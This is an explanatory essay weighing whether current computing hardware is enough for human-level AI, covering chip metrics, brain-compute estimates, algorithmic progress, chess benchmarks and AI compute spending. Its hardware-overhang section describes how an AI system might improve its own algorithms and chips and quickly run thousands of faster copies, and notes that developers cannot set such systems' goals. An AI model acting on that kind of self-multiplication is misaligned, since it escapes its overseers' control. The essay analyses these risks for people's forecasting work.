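# Hardware price-performance, algorithmic progress, and whether computing hardware is already enough for human-level AI

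## The quantities compared and what "enough hardware" can mean

Human-level AI, meaning AI that can do cognitive tasks about as well as people can, would require both computing hardware and software. Both have been improving exponentially. Chip makers sell more computation per dollar every year, and AI researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. Well-known forecasts by Hans Moravec in 1998 and Ray Kurzweil in 2005 extended the hardware trend to the point where available computers would match the human brain. Writers now disagree about whether computers have passed that point and what would follow if they had.

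Some people argue that the hardware for human-level AI already exists and only the software is missing. Others argue that progress still depends on more computing power, which researchers need both to find better methods and to benefit from them. A third group thinks that comparisons between computers and brains settle little. The three groups do not always compare the same quantities or state what the hardware has to be enough for.

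### Chips

A transistor is a small semiconductor component in which a voltage or current at one terminal controls the current through the others. In a digital chip, it acts as a switch that is either on (1) or off (0), and engineers combine these switches into circuits that do logic and arithmetic. Intel's 4004, the first single-chip processor, had 2,250 transistors in 1971, while Nvidia's Rubin, a 2026 AI chip, has 336 billion.

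Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip. Clock speed is the number of ticks per second of the signal that keeps the circuits in step. A chip with twice the transistors and the same clock speed may do more per tick, but it has the same number of ticks per second. Serial speed and throughput differ in a similar way. Serial speed is how fast a machine completes steps that depend on one another, while throughput is the total work it does per second, including work done in parallel. Adding a second identical chip doubles throughput but does not change serial speed.

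The usual measure of throughput for AI is FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations per second. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) defines a floating-point operation, or FLOP, as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer stores in a form like scientific notation. Each FLOP consists of a series of much simpler logic operations, so the rate at which a chip does arithmetic is not the rate at which a transistor can switch.

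FLOP/s figures also depend on how precise the numbers are, so a newer chip can have a lower figure than an older one without being slower. Carlsmith credits Nvidia's V100, a graphics processing unit (GPU, a chip type that came from computer graphics and now does most AI work), with up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but it reaches that peak only in a format less precise than 32-bit. The research organisation Epoch AI lists the much newer Blackwell Ultra (2025) at 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven significant digits.

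Price-performance is the computing performance a dollar buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures it in 32-bit FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar. It can grow at a different rate from chip speed. Epoch AI finds that the 16-bit FLOP/s of AI chips has risen 36% a year, and estimates that performance per dollar, weighted by what buyers spent between 2023 and 2025, has grown about 49% a year.

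None of these quantities measures memory capacity or the speed at which a machine moves data between memory and processor. Carlsmith calls this a key limitation of his focus on FLOP/s, since arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data. He cites Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulation, which would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its connections. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

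### Neurons

The brain's counterpart to all this is a network of neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and the voltage briefly jumps, producing a spike. The spike travels down a long fibre, the axon, to junctions with other cells, called synapses, where it can release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to spike. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his longer study, Carlsmith (2020) estimates that the human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and thinks an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 per second most plausible. Multiplying synapses by firing rate gives about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses per second. Converting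 this figure to FLOP/s requires estimating how much arithmetic it takes to reproduce what one spike does at one synapse, and neuroscientists have not agreed on the amount.

### Algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance with given methods and data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5 and does better on a range of tests. Algorithmic progress is the increase in this efficiency over time. The name is slightly misleading because, as Epoch AI notes in its *Gradient Updates* newsletter, most published measurements also count gains from better training data.

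Researchers put algorithms and hardware on one scale using effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gain since some reference date. Suppose a model scores 70% on a test after 10²⁴ FLOP of training, and a new method reaches 70% with half as much. The efficiency gain is 2, so a developer who still uses 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With the old method, training an equally capable model would have taken twice the hardware or twice the time.

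The example assumes that the method halves the computation needed for a training run of any size. A scale-dependent improvement is a change of method whose efficiency gain grows with training compute. It might save half the computation in a small run and nine tenths in a very large one. Its contribution to effective compute therefore depends on the size of the run, and a developer who never does large runs gets little of the benefit.

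Training compute, the computation used to produce a model, is different from inference compute, the computation used each time the model runs. Carlsmith cites the image classifier ResNet-152, which uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times more. At the V100's peak rate, classifying one picture would take a tenth of a millisecond and training would take more than a day.

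### Doubling times

Writers usually give exponential trends as doubling times, and small differences between doubling times are easy to underrate. If a quantity doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year and 2^(120/T) in ten years.

| Doubling time | Factor in one year | Factor in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | about 1.4 | 32 |
| 12 months | 2 | 1,024 |
| 8 months | about 2.8 | about 33,000 |

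Over a decade, a quantity that doubles every eight months grows by a factor about a thousand times larger than one that doubles every two years. Errors in measuring the doubling time also compound. If the true doubling time in the last row were nine months instead of eight, the ten-year factor would be about 10,000, less than a third of the figure in the table.

Conversely, growth of 36% a year means a doubling time of 12/log₂(1.36), or about 27 months. When two trends both increase what a budget buys, their yearly growth factors multiply. If price-performance doubled every 24 months and algorithmic efficiency every 8, a fixed sum would buy four times as much effective compute each year and about a million times as much after ten years. Those doubling times are only illustrative. The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is that training efficiency actually improves about tenfold a year, with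 an 80% range of 2 to 50 times.

### Enough for what?

"Is the hardware enough?" runs at least four questions together, and they can have different answers.

The most modest meaning of "enough hardware" is that existing machines could run a human-level system if somebody handed over the finished program. Carlsmith addresses this possibility and compares it to counting bricks. Someone who wants to build a bridge, and knows of a brick bridge over the same river, can count its 100,000 bricks and conclude that 100,000 are enough, though a cleverer design might need far fewer. Likewise, an estimate of the brain's computation is evidence that a certain amount of computation would be enough, given the right software, but it doesn't establish the minimum.

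Computer chess shows that hardware can be enough for a program nobody has yet written. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the modern program Stockfish plays at the same level on a 486 personal computer from 1994. This comparison somewhat favors classical chess programs, because programs that rely on neural networks, the kind of software behind current AI, lose more of their strength on slow machines.

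A machine that can run a system may be far too small to train it. The gap is large for ResNet-152 and for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which played about 5 million games against itself in training. Training also makes it harder to separate hardware from software, a distinction the dispute depends on, because, as Carlsmith observes, it turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. Anyone who claims that only the software is missing therefore has to explain whether more hardware is the way to get it.

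Another quantity is the hardware needed to discover how to build human-level AI. Researchers try methods that fail, and an improvement whose benefit grows with scale may look unremarkable in the small experiments that a modest budget allows. Bengio and colleagues report that most of AI companies' spending on computation goes to research and development, and that it can take a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm helped. The chess result is no evidence on this question, because the fact that a 1994 computer can run Stockfish does not show that programmers with nothing better than 1994 computers would have developed it.

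Whether the hardware is affordable is a separate question. Carlsmith put the price of a V100 at about $10,000 in 2020. At that price, a human-level program that needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would have required ten chips costing $100,000, which is comparable to a few years of an employee's salary. One that needed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would have required a thousand chips costing $10 million, and almost no employer would have paid that. Both sums leave out electricity and memory, and they assume that chips run at their peak, which they seldom do. Adding up the world's existing machines would also be misleading, because the same AI work can cost tens to thousands of times more on older or general-purpose chips, according to *AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

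The price of hardware when the software for powerful AI arrives affects how common the first systems will be. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses its title term for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time the software does. Owners could use that hardware to run the new software, so there would probably be a great many such systems soon after the first. If the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, the first systems stay rare.

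*Taboo compute overhang*, another LessWrong post, reports that researchers use the term in several ways, and that the author's friends most often took it to mean that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post dismisses this notion as useless because, if methods were arbitrarily good, very little hardware would be enough to train human-level AI, so the claim means little unless it specifies how good the methods are. A commenter replied that it is still worth asking whether the field is one or a few easily found insights away from building such a system with much less computation than today's largest training runs use. That seems right, but it concedes the post's main point, since the claim then depends mostly on how hard the missing insights are to find, which counting chips cannot determine.

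### Feasibility and date

Human-level AI is feasible in principle on existing hardware if some program would produce it there. Forecasting when it will arrive also requires assuming that people will find the program and have the data and money to train it, and estimating how long all this will take. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, but he adds that this does not imply that such systems will appear soon. Moravec and Kurzweil also recognized this distinction. Moravec's dates depend on a further premise, that computing power set the pace of AI under the circumstances of the time.

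A later method, known as biological anchors, includes the cost of training in the forecast. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* describes it as a way to estimate what it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks people do, and when that will be cheap enough for someone to try. The result is a range of years that depends on the assumed growth in price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. It also depends on whether training at that size would produce those abilities, and Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that researchers cannot reliably predict when a specific capability will emerge.

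## The case that existing hardware is enough and software is missing

Most people who think the hardware for human-level AI already exists argue from the brain. Set out in steps, their reasoning is:

1. The human brain is a physical system, and it produces human-level intelligence.
2. The brain does a finite amount of useful computation per second, so a machine that did as much would be fast enough if it had the right program.
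3. Existing machines can do at least that much.
4. Existing machines could therefore run human-level AI, and what they lack is the program.

Some of them add that transistors switch far faster than neurons fire.

The brain is physical and does a finite amount of computation, which shows only that some possible computer could run a human-level system. Concluding that today's machines could run one requires comparing them with the brain, and if the brain's figure is small enough, such a system would also be affordable. The four steps don't address how much hardware it takes to train the system or to discover how to build it. To conclude that existing hardware is enough for those tasks, one must also assume that machines can learn with about as little computation as a growing child and that researchers can find the missing ideas without enormous experiments.

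### Running the program

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, gives an unusually detailed version of this argument in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He gives a 75% probability that a single high-end gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run human-level AI at human speed, and an 85% probability that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run it at no less than a fifth of human speed. He counts a system as human-level only if it could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He also assumes that the method has been widely known for three years and that people have spent those years making it efficient, so the 75% is not a forecast of when anyone will have the program.

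Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's estimate of how many spikes arrive at synapses, but thinks the upper end is too high and uses 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ per second. At one FLOP per spike, the brain would need at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of the figure Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. An RTX 4090 can do about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

He regards even this as a very conservative upper bound, because engineers who understood the brain's learning method would program it directly instead of simulating neurons. A laptop, for example, takes orders of magnitude longer to multiply two numbers by simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor than by multiplying them directly. Byrnes later added the example of a programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful emulator of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 console that ran at about 3 MHz. The programmer struggled to get it up to full speed on a 3 GHz PC, though rougher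 emulators had run well on 25 MHz PCs in the 1990s.

Both examples make it plausible that direct programming would take less computation than simulation. We can't tell from them how much less, because nobody yet knows what method engineers would program. Byrnes suggests perhaps a hundredfold reduction, but acknowledges that he doesn't justify the number.

He also tries to account for memory, which a count of FLOP/s leaves out. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, but he originally estimated that an adult stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information. He assumed that a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, holds roughly the sort of knowledge found in a 2022 language model. An RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, so it could read that much information a hundred times a second.

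In 2024 Byrnes raised the ceiling to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The new ceiling is well above the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed, so the estimate alone no longer shows that one such PC would be enough, but he kept his headline probabilities.

Byrnes worries most that researchers will miss some principle the brain uses to save computation, and will make up for it with scale. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus seemed to expect something similar. When he wrote, their median estimate of the computing power human-parity AI would need five years after its first demonstration was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 3,000 times his bound. Byrnes points out that the Metaculus question set a much lower bar than matching von Neumann, and that an oversized language model might meet it by brute force.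 If so, the two figures are for different machines and needn't conflict.

Byrnes quotes a far stronger claim from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could probably achieve human-equivalent thought on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, and that human programmers might eventually do so on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes knows of no written argument for this and doubts the claim about the 286, which can address only 16 megabytes of memory. Yudkowsky also says he doesn't know whether people would need a hundred years or a thousand to get close. If the software is that far off, old hardware might be enough in principle, but it would be odd to call software the only thing missing.

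### Training it and finding the method

Byrnes also compares the computation needed to train people and AI. Raising a newborn into a competent twenty-year-old engineer takes about twenty times the computation that the engineer's brain then does in a year of work. For AI, he cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes, that the same ratio might be several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference except that the algorithms are different.

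If the human ratio held for machines, training would take little compute. Twenty years at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which a thousand RTX 4090s at peak speed could do in about a week if the learning could be split among them. Jacob Cannell, whose criticism Byrnes reports, thinks training would take about a thousand graphics cards because of the memory it requires.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes expects a new kind of AI, rather than large language models, to lead to superintelligence, and to need "frighteningly little training compute" by the standards of those models. He also thinks researchers will need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work to get this AI from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent. On his view, existing hardware is enough both to train and to run the system, and one chip per human equivalent may be plenty.

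*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes two schools of thought about how much work it takes to make machine learning efficient. One holds that soon after people start applying machine learning to a particular task, they get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The other expects a long series of improvements that together save orders of magnitude of computation but take thousands of person-years to find. Byrnes belongs to the first school, so he expects little work to be needed. He reads the history of language models as mild support for this view, though he calls the analogy weak evidence and says he hasn't checked other cases. He adds that the kind of AI he expects would not get its abilities from training data, and that researchers could test changes to it quickly because each training run would be small. Both points depend on his being right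 about a system nobody has built.

In 2021, lsusr, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, made a similar forecast. *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang* claims that the kind of neural networks used at the time learn too little from their data to beat people at everything, however large they are made, and that the brain uses a radically different learning algorithm. According to the post, a handful of scientific papers could describe this algorithm. It would be running at scale on computers less than ten years after it became public, and within another ten years a start-up could afford to run it at a level beyond the smartest person alive.

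*[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2* gives the reasons by going through what might be holding AI back. lsusr argues that data can't be the limit, because the internet holds more of it than a person's genes and life experience combined. Hardware isn't the limit yet either, because more of it wouldn't bring existing algorithms to human level. Writing the code should be easy if the algorithm is short. lsusr concludes that the limit is a missing theoretical insight, since nobody knows how mammalian brains work.

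The claim about length carries much of this argument, and lsusr calls it "just gut instinct". Asked how likely the predictions were, lsusr answered "at least 10%", which is low for a forecast with so definite a title. (The title also caused confusion. Readers pointed out that the usual name for hardware running ahead of algorithms is a hardware overhang, and lsusr agreed that this was the situation meant.)

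One commenter thought it 75% likely that a few papers could describe the algorithm, but put the chance of its running at scale within ten years far below 5%. The commenter reasoned that a computer has about as many transistors as the brain has neurons, but each neuron has thousands of connections and each transistor perhaps ten. That comparison leaves out how fast the parts work, so it is weak evidence. Another commenter raised the more serious difficulty that superintelligence might come from better algorithms on existing hardware or from existing algorithms on more hardware. Even if today's machines are sufficient, then, more hardware might produce superintelligence without the missing insight, and might do so first.

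### Hardware overhang

AI Impacts describes a hardware overhang, in which the missing software arrives when the hardware to run it is already plentiful. The effect depends on how small a share of the world's chips one system needs. If a system needs a thousandth of the chips that owners can divert to it, a thousand systems can run on the day the software exists. The number could be far larger if Byrnes is right that one RTX 4090 is enough for a system. He mentions reports that Nvidia had sold 130,000 of those cards by early 2023, mostly to people with gaming PCs, which would have been enough for 130,000 systems.

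Some people have concluded that it would be safer to build powerful AI early, while the smartest systems still take up nearly all the world's computing hardware. Nobody could then suddenly switch on thousands more, and society would have time to adapt. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that shorter timelines would probably mean a slower takeoff because there would be less of an overhang. Byrnes answers that if a gaming PC is enough, the overhang has existed for years and hurrying will not prevent it.

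Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument without assuming that human-level AI needs little hardware. Their reply is in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee to human abilities was gradual from one generation to the next, but too quick by evolutionary standards for other animals to adapt. An AI that at first needed a large part of the world's computers might likewise be clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs. The same resources could then run a thousand AIs, each thinking much faster than people.

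They see plenty of room for such savings, since a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person about as much as a large light bulb. But this comparison combines savings from better algorithms, which do fewer operations and so help on the chips people already own, with savings from better chips, which use less energy per operation but have to be manufactured first. The electricity figures don't show how much of the gap comes from each.

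Their other argument doesn't depend on thresholds. If computing power limits how fast developers can train AI, and running it takes much less, then the end of training creates an overhang. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁵ FLOP over about four months, or 10⁷ seconds. The developer needs machines that do 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. If one copy of the finished system runs on 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, those machines can run 10,000 copies as soon as training stops. Developers can therefore be short of hardware for training and still have plenty to run the finished system, and building AI early would not avoid this overhang.

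Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a steady supply of smarter and smarter AIs would teach anyone how to make them safe, because developers grow these systems without knowing how to give them particular goals. They note that Altman later rushed to build far more computing hardware, which adds to an overhang. This is stronger evidence that Altman was inconsistent than that his argument was wrong.

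### The evidence from chess

Chess is one of the few areas where we can measure how far hardware ran ahead of software. In 1997, Deep Blue needed 30 processors and 480 specially designed chess chips to beat Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post, hippke asked what hardware a later program would have needed to do the same. He ran Stockfish 8 on a modern machine, limited how many positions it could search, and had it play 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. He then used old benchmark results to work out which year's computers could have searched that many positions in a tournament game.

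Stockfish fell to Kasparov's level, about 2,850 on the Elo chess rating scale, when it ran at 68 million instructions per second, slightly less than the speed of a 486 computer from 1994, which could do about 70 million. Hippke concluded that better software improved play as much as two to three orders of magnitude more computation would, or somewhat more than ten years of hardware progress.

In 2021 hippke repeated the conversion using the number of positions Stockfish actually searches per second on various processors. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Stockfish reaches Kasparov's level on a 1997 PC, three years later than in his first estimate. PC programs of the period didn't reach that level until about 2006, so the gap is still around ten years. Hippke thinks the newer estimate is more realistic. His simulated 486 had a gigabyte of memory, which he admits was almost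 unheard of at the time, but he later found that memory size changes Stockfish's strength by only a few Elo points.

The same measurements show a limit to what software can do. Halving the search from about 17 million positions per move lowered Stockfish's rating by only 14 Elo points, but halving it from 8,500 lowered the rating by 335. Even an excellent program plays badly on a slow enough machine, so the result doesn't support the idea that clever programming can make up for every shortage of hardware.

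Some of the progress in chess software might also come from programmers adapting their programs to faster computers. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, raised this possibility in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) and asked for tests of new programs on old hardware and old programs on new hardware. The concern barely applies to the Kasparov result, because Stockfish ran on far less computing power than its programmers designed it for.

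In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke tried to measure how much of the improvement in chess programs came from software. His first attempt failed because Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 of its games against a modern Stockfish, which left no way to tell how much weaker it was. He then compared two versions of Stockfish and found that the 2013 version needed 32 times as much computation to match the 2021 version. Good PC processors had become about eight times faster in those eight years. He estimated that software accounted for 50 to 70% of the rise in playing strength, although he tested only short games.

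Faster computers also helped programmers improve the software. According to hippke, Stockfish's developers check changes by playing thousands of very fast games. A good desktop processor from 2021 searches about 71 million positions per second, while a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 searches about 6,200. At those speeds, the older chip would have needed more than thirty years to search as many positions as the newer one does in a day of testing.

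How far this applies outside chess is uncertain. Similar numbers come from programs for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran modern programs on 20-year-old hardware and 20-year-old programs on modern hardware, and found that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts the saving since the early 2000s at roughly 100 to 1,000 times. But a commenter on Christiano's post objected that chess is easy to study because its software improved slowly and steadily for decades. For some problems, a single paper has cut the computation by many orders of magnitude, while for others almost all the gains have come from hardware.

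Neural programs are a further reason for caution. They lose more strength on slow machines than other programs do. Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a 1990s Pentium, and some networks are too large to run on old machines. Another commenter on Christiano's post reported that KataGo, a neural Go program, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core without searching ahead, and that older programs couldn't match it even on large computing clusters. But the commenter thought it implausible that anyone could have trained such a network on ordinary processors, let alone on those of twenty years earlier.

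## The case that progress still depends on more computing power

People who think progress still depends on more computing power argue that developing an AI system takes far more hardware than running it. They can grant that the brain needs no more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and that a gaming PC could run the finished system. Their argument is that developers produce a system's abilities by training it rather than writing them by hand, and learn how to train it by running experiments, both of which require computing power.

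### Training and experiments

A machine that does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would need more than 3,000 years for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and developers spend more on other research computing than on final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only 9.6% going to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

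The main reason to think that researchers can't avoid the expense of large experiments is that some improvements depend on scale, and a researcher who could run only small experiments might discard them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for experiments and for training among the things that could hold back progress even when AI systems do much of the research. If the method missing for human-level AI depends on scale, it is still software, but researchers would need more hardware to find it.

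### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers who treat the available computation as fixed can improve their programs only by adding what they know about the subject, which works for the length of a research project. Soon afterwards, much more computation becomes available, and the general methods that can use it pull ahead.

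Chess researchers spent years on programs that used human understanding of the game, and then Deep Blue won by massive search. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, except that the winning programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, entrants that drew on knowledge of words and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other hand-chosen features.

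Sutton's essay gives four examples and no measurements. The line between built-in knowledge and general methods is also less clear than he suggests. The vision networks he favours use convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image and so builds in a human idea about images.

Sutton's lesson also doesn't establish how much computation is enough. Byrnes and lsusr expect the missing piece to be a general learning algorithm, the sort of method Sutton recommends, so they could accept his whole essay and still think existing hardware will do. The history better supports the claim that success comes first on expensive hardware and economical versions follow. For example, chess programs on PCs caught up with Deep Blue only years later. Language models seem to fit this pattern too, since they have so far gained more from extra compute than from better algorithms.

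### The XLab study

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), examined whether the most important improvements to language models depended on scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, they compared each new method with its predecessor at a lower and a higher level of compute. They called a method compute-independent if the gain was similar at both levels, and compute-dependent if it helped a lot at the higher level but did little or caused harm at the lower one. They measured the gain as the efficiency gain that goes into effective compute, so 2 means half the compute for the same performance.

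Sanderson and colleagues classified seven improvements and estimated most of the gains from figures in earlier publications. The largest gain came from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It processes all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text at once, while older designs read them one after another, and it uses a mechanism called attention to relate each token to the others. In translation tests from 2017, an earlier model had taken 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and a Transformer that did at least as well took 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a gain of more than 20 times. A larger Transformer took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match a group of combined models that had taken 1.2 × 10²¹, a gain of about 50 times. They call the Transformer compute-dependent because attention adds a lot of overhead and earlier research had found an older design more efficient at small scale.

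The team then trained small versions of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They added one improvement at a time and recorded how many training steps the model took to match the baseline's final prediction error. If the modified model never reached that error, they compared how quickly the two models reached the modified model's lowest error.

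| Improvement | Class | Gain estimated from publications | Gain in test, 50 million parameters | Gain in test, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | dependent | 20–50 | no test | no test |
| Mixture of experts (runs only part of the network for each token) | dependent | 7–11 | no test | no test |
| Sparse attention (relates each token to only some others) | dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
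| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | dependent | about 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary embedding (encodes word order) | independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation (keeps values in a steady range) | independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention (moves less data within the chip) | independent | 1, but 2–4 times faster | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three together | independent | no estimate | 3.48 | 1.80 |

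Both compute-dependent methods tested made the smaller model worse and made little difference to the larger one, as the team had expected. Josephson (2025), a member of the team, concludes in his summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. He attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent methods. Multiplying the published estimates within each class gives gains of roughly 700 to 3,900 times for the dependent methods and 3 times for the independent ones, and comparing these products gives about the same share. But gains that multiply are better compared on a logarithmic scale, where the dependent share is a little under 90%.

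The experiments only weakly support such a strong conclusion. They left out the two methods with the largest estimated gains, and the two model sizes differ by only about a factor of two. The team stopped training after 50,000 steps, but a full-size model of this type needs about 600,000 to converge. The figures for the dependent methods in the larger model also look wrong. Both methods reached a lower error than the baseline, so their gains should be at least 1 by the paper's definition.

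The combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model doubled in size, although by definition it should have stayed about the same. Short training runs might explain this. If the decline is real, small experiments can overrate an improvement as well as underrate one, which is another reason to test at scale.

Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study better training data, reinforcement learning or techniques that use more compute when a model runs. They also write that a method is compute-dependent if its largest benefits appear with large amounts of compute, even if researchers first identify it in small experiments. This claim is more modest than Josephson's, because researchers could need large compute to benefit fully from an idea but not to find it.

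### How much compute past discoveries took

The Transformer shows the difference. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) added up the training compute reported in the original papers for innovations used in two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The Transformer paper's experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs. A single RTX 4090 at peak speed could do as much in under six days. At this scale, the researchers had already measured the large gains in translation.

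Barnett catalogued 36 innovations. About half could have been developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with no more hardware than eight of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. A quarter took almost no FLOP, in many cases because they produce the same result more efficiently and so can be checked without a long training run. Some of these still need a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training over many GPUs, took negligible FLOP to develop but required a system capable of 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

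His totals leave out failed experiments, the earlier research behind each paper and many later checks at larger scale, so the researchers used more compute than he counted. But they might have managed with less, since nobody was forcing them to economise.

Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the amount used has grown about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips have become cheaper. At that rate the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. Perhaps discoveries that need little compute are running out, or researchers use whatever hardware they have. Barnett finds that teams with more hardware used more FLOP, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

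Josephson reports a related objection from Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve itself. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few developers can do runs at the largest scale. Josephson replies that what leading developers now call a small experiment may use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has said that its researchers try many ideas at small scale, test the promising ones at medium scale, and combine those that still work in larger experiments. A developer with more chips can try more ideas at every stage, including ideas that would work on any hardware.

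*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how well research effort can substitute for compute. In its baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so more or better researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In a second model, which accounts for experiments that grow along with the largest AI systems, they are strong complements, so extra effort achieves little without extra compute. The data are thin, and the result depends on whether progress needs experiments near the largest scale, which is disputed.

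### What spending on chips shows

Developers and their suppliers behave as if they need more hardware. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that, as of late October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned $720 billion to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitments for computing in 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic's contracts for future capacity total roughly $800 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

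Most of the capital spending is poor evidence about human-level AI, because cloud companies rent their machines to customers. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in a year and that Google can't meet demand for its data centres. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers. A company that expected AI to improve no further could still profit from buying chips to meet this demand.

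Developers' research spending is stronger evidence. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of that went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Its managers evidently believe that more compute gets them better models sooner. But a developer that has to match its rivals next year would buy the compute even if it thought someone would eventually find a method needing a thousandth as much. The purchases show that managers expect more compute to be profitable, but human-level AI may still be possible without it. Managers can also be wrong about what will be profitable. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lost about $900 billion in market value in one day in October 2026, as investors worried about the cost of AI.

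### Whether the need for compute is temporary

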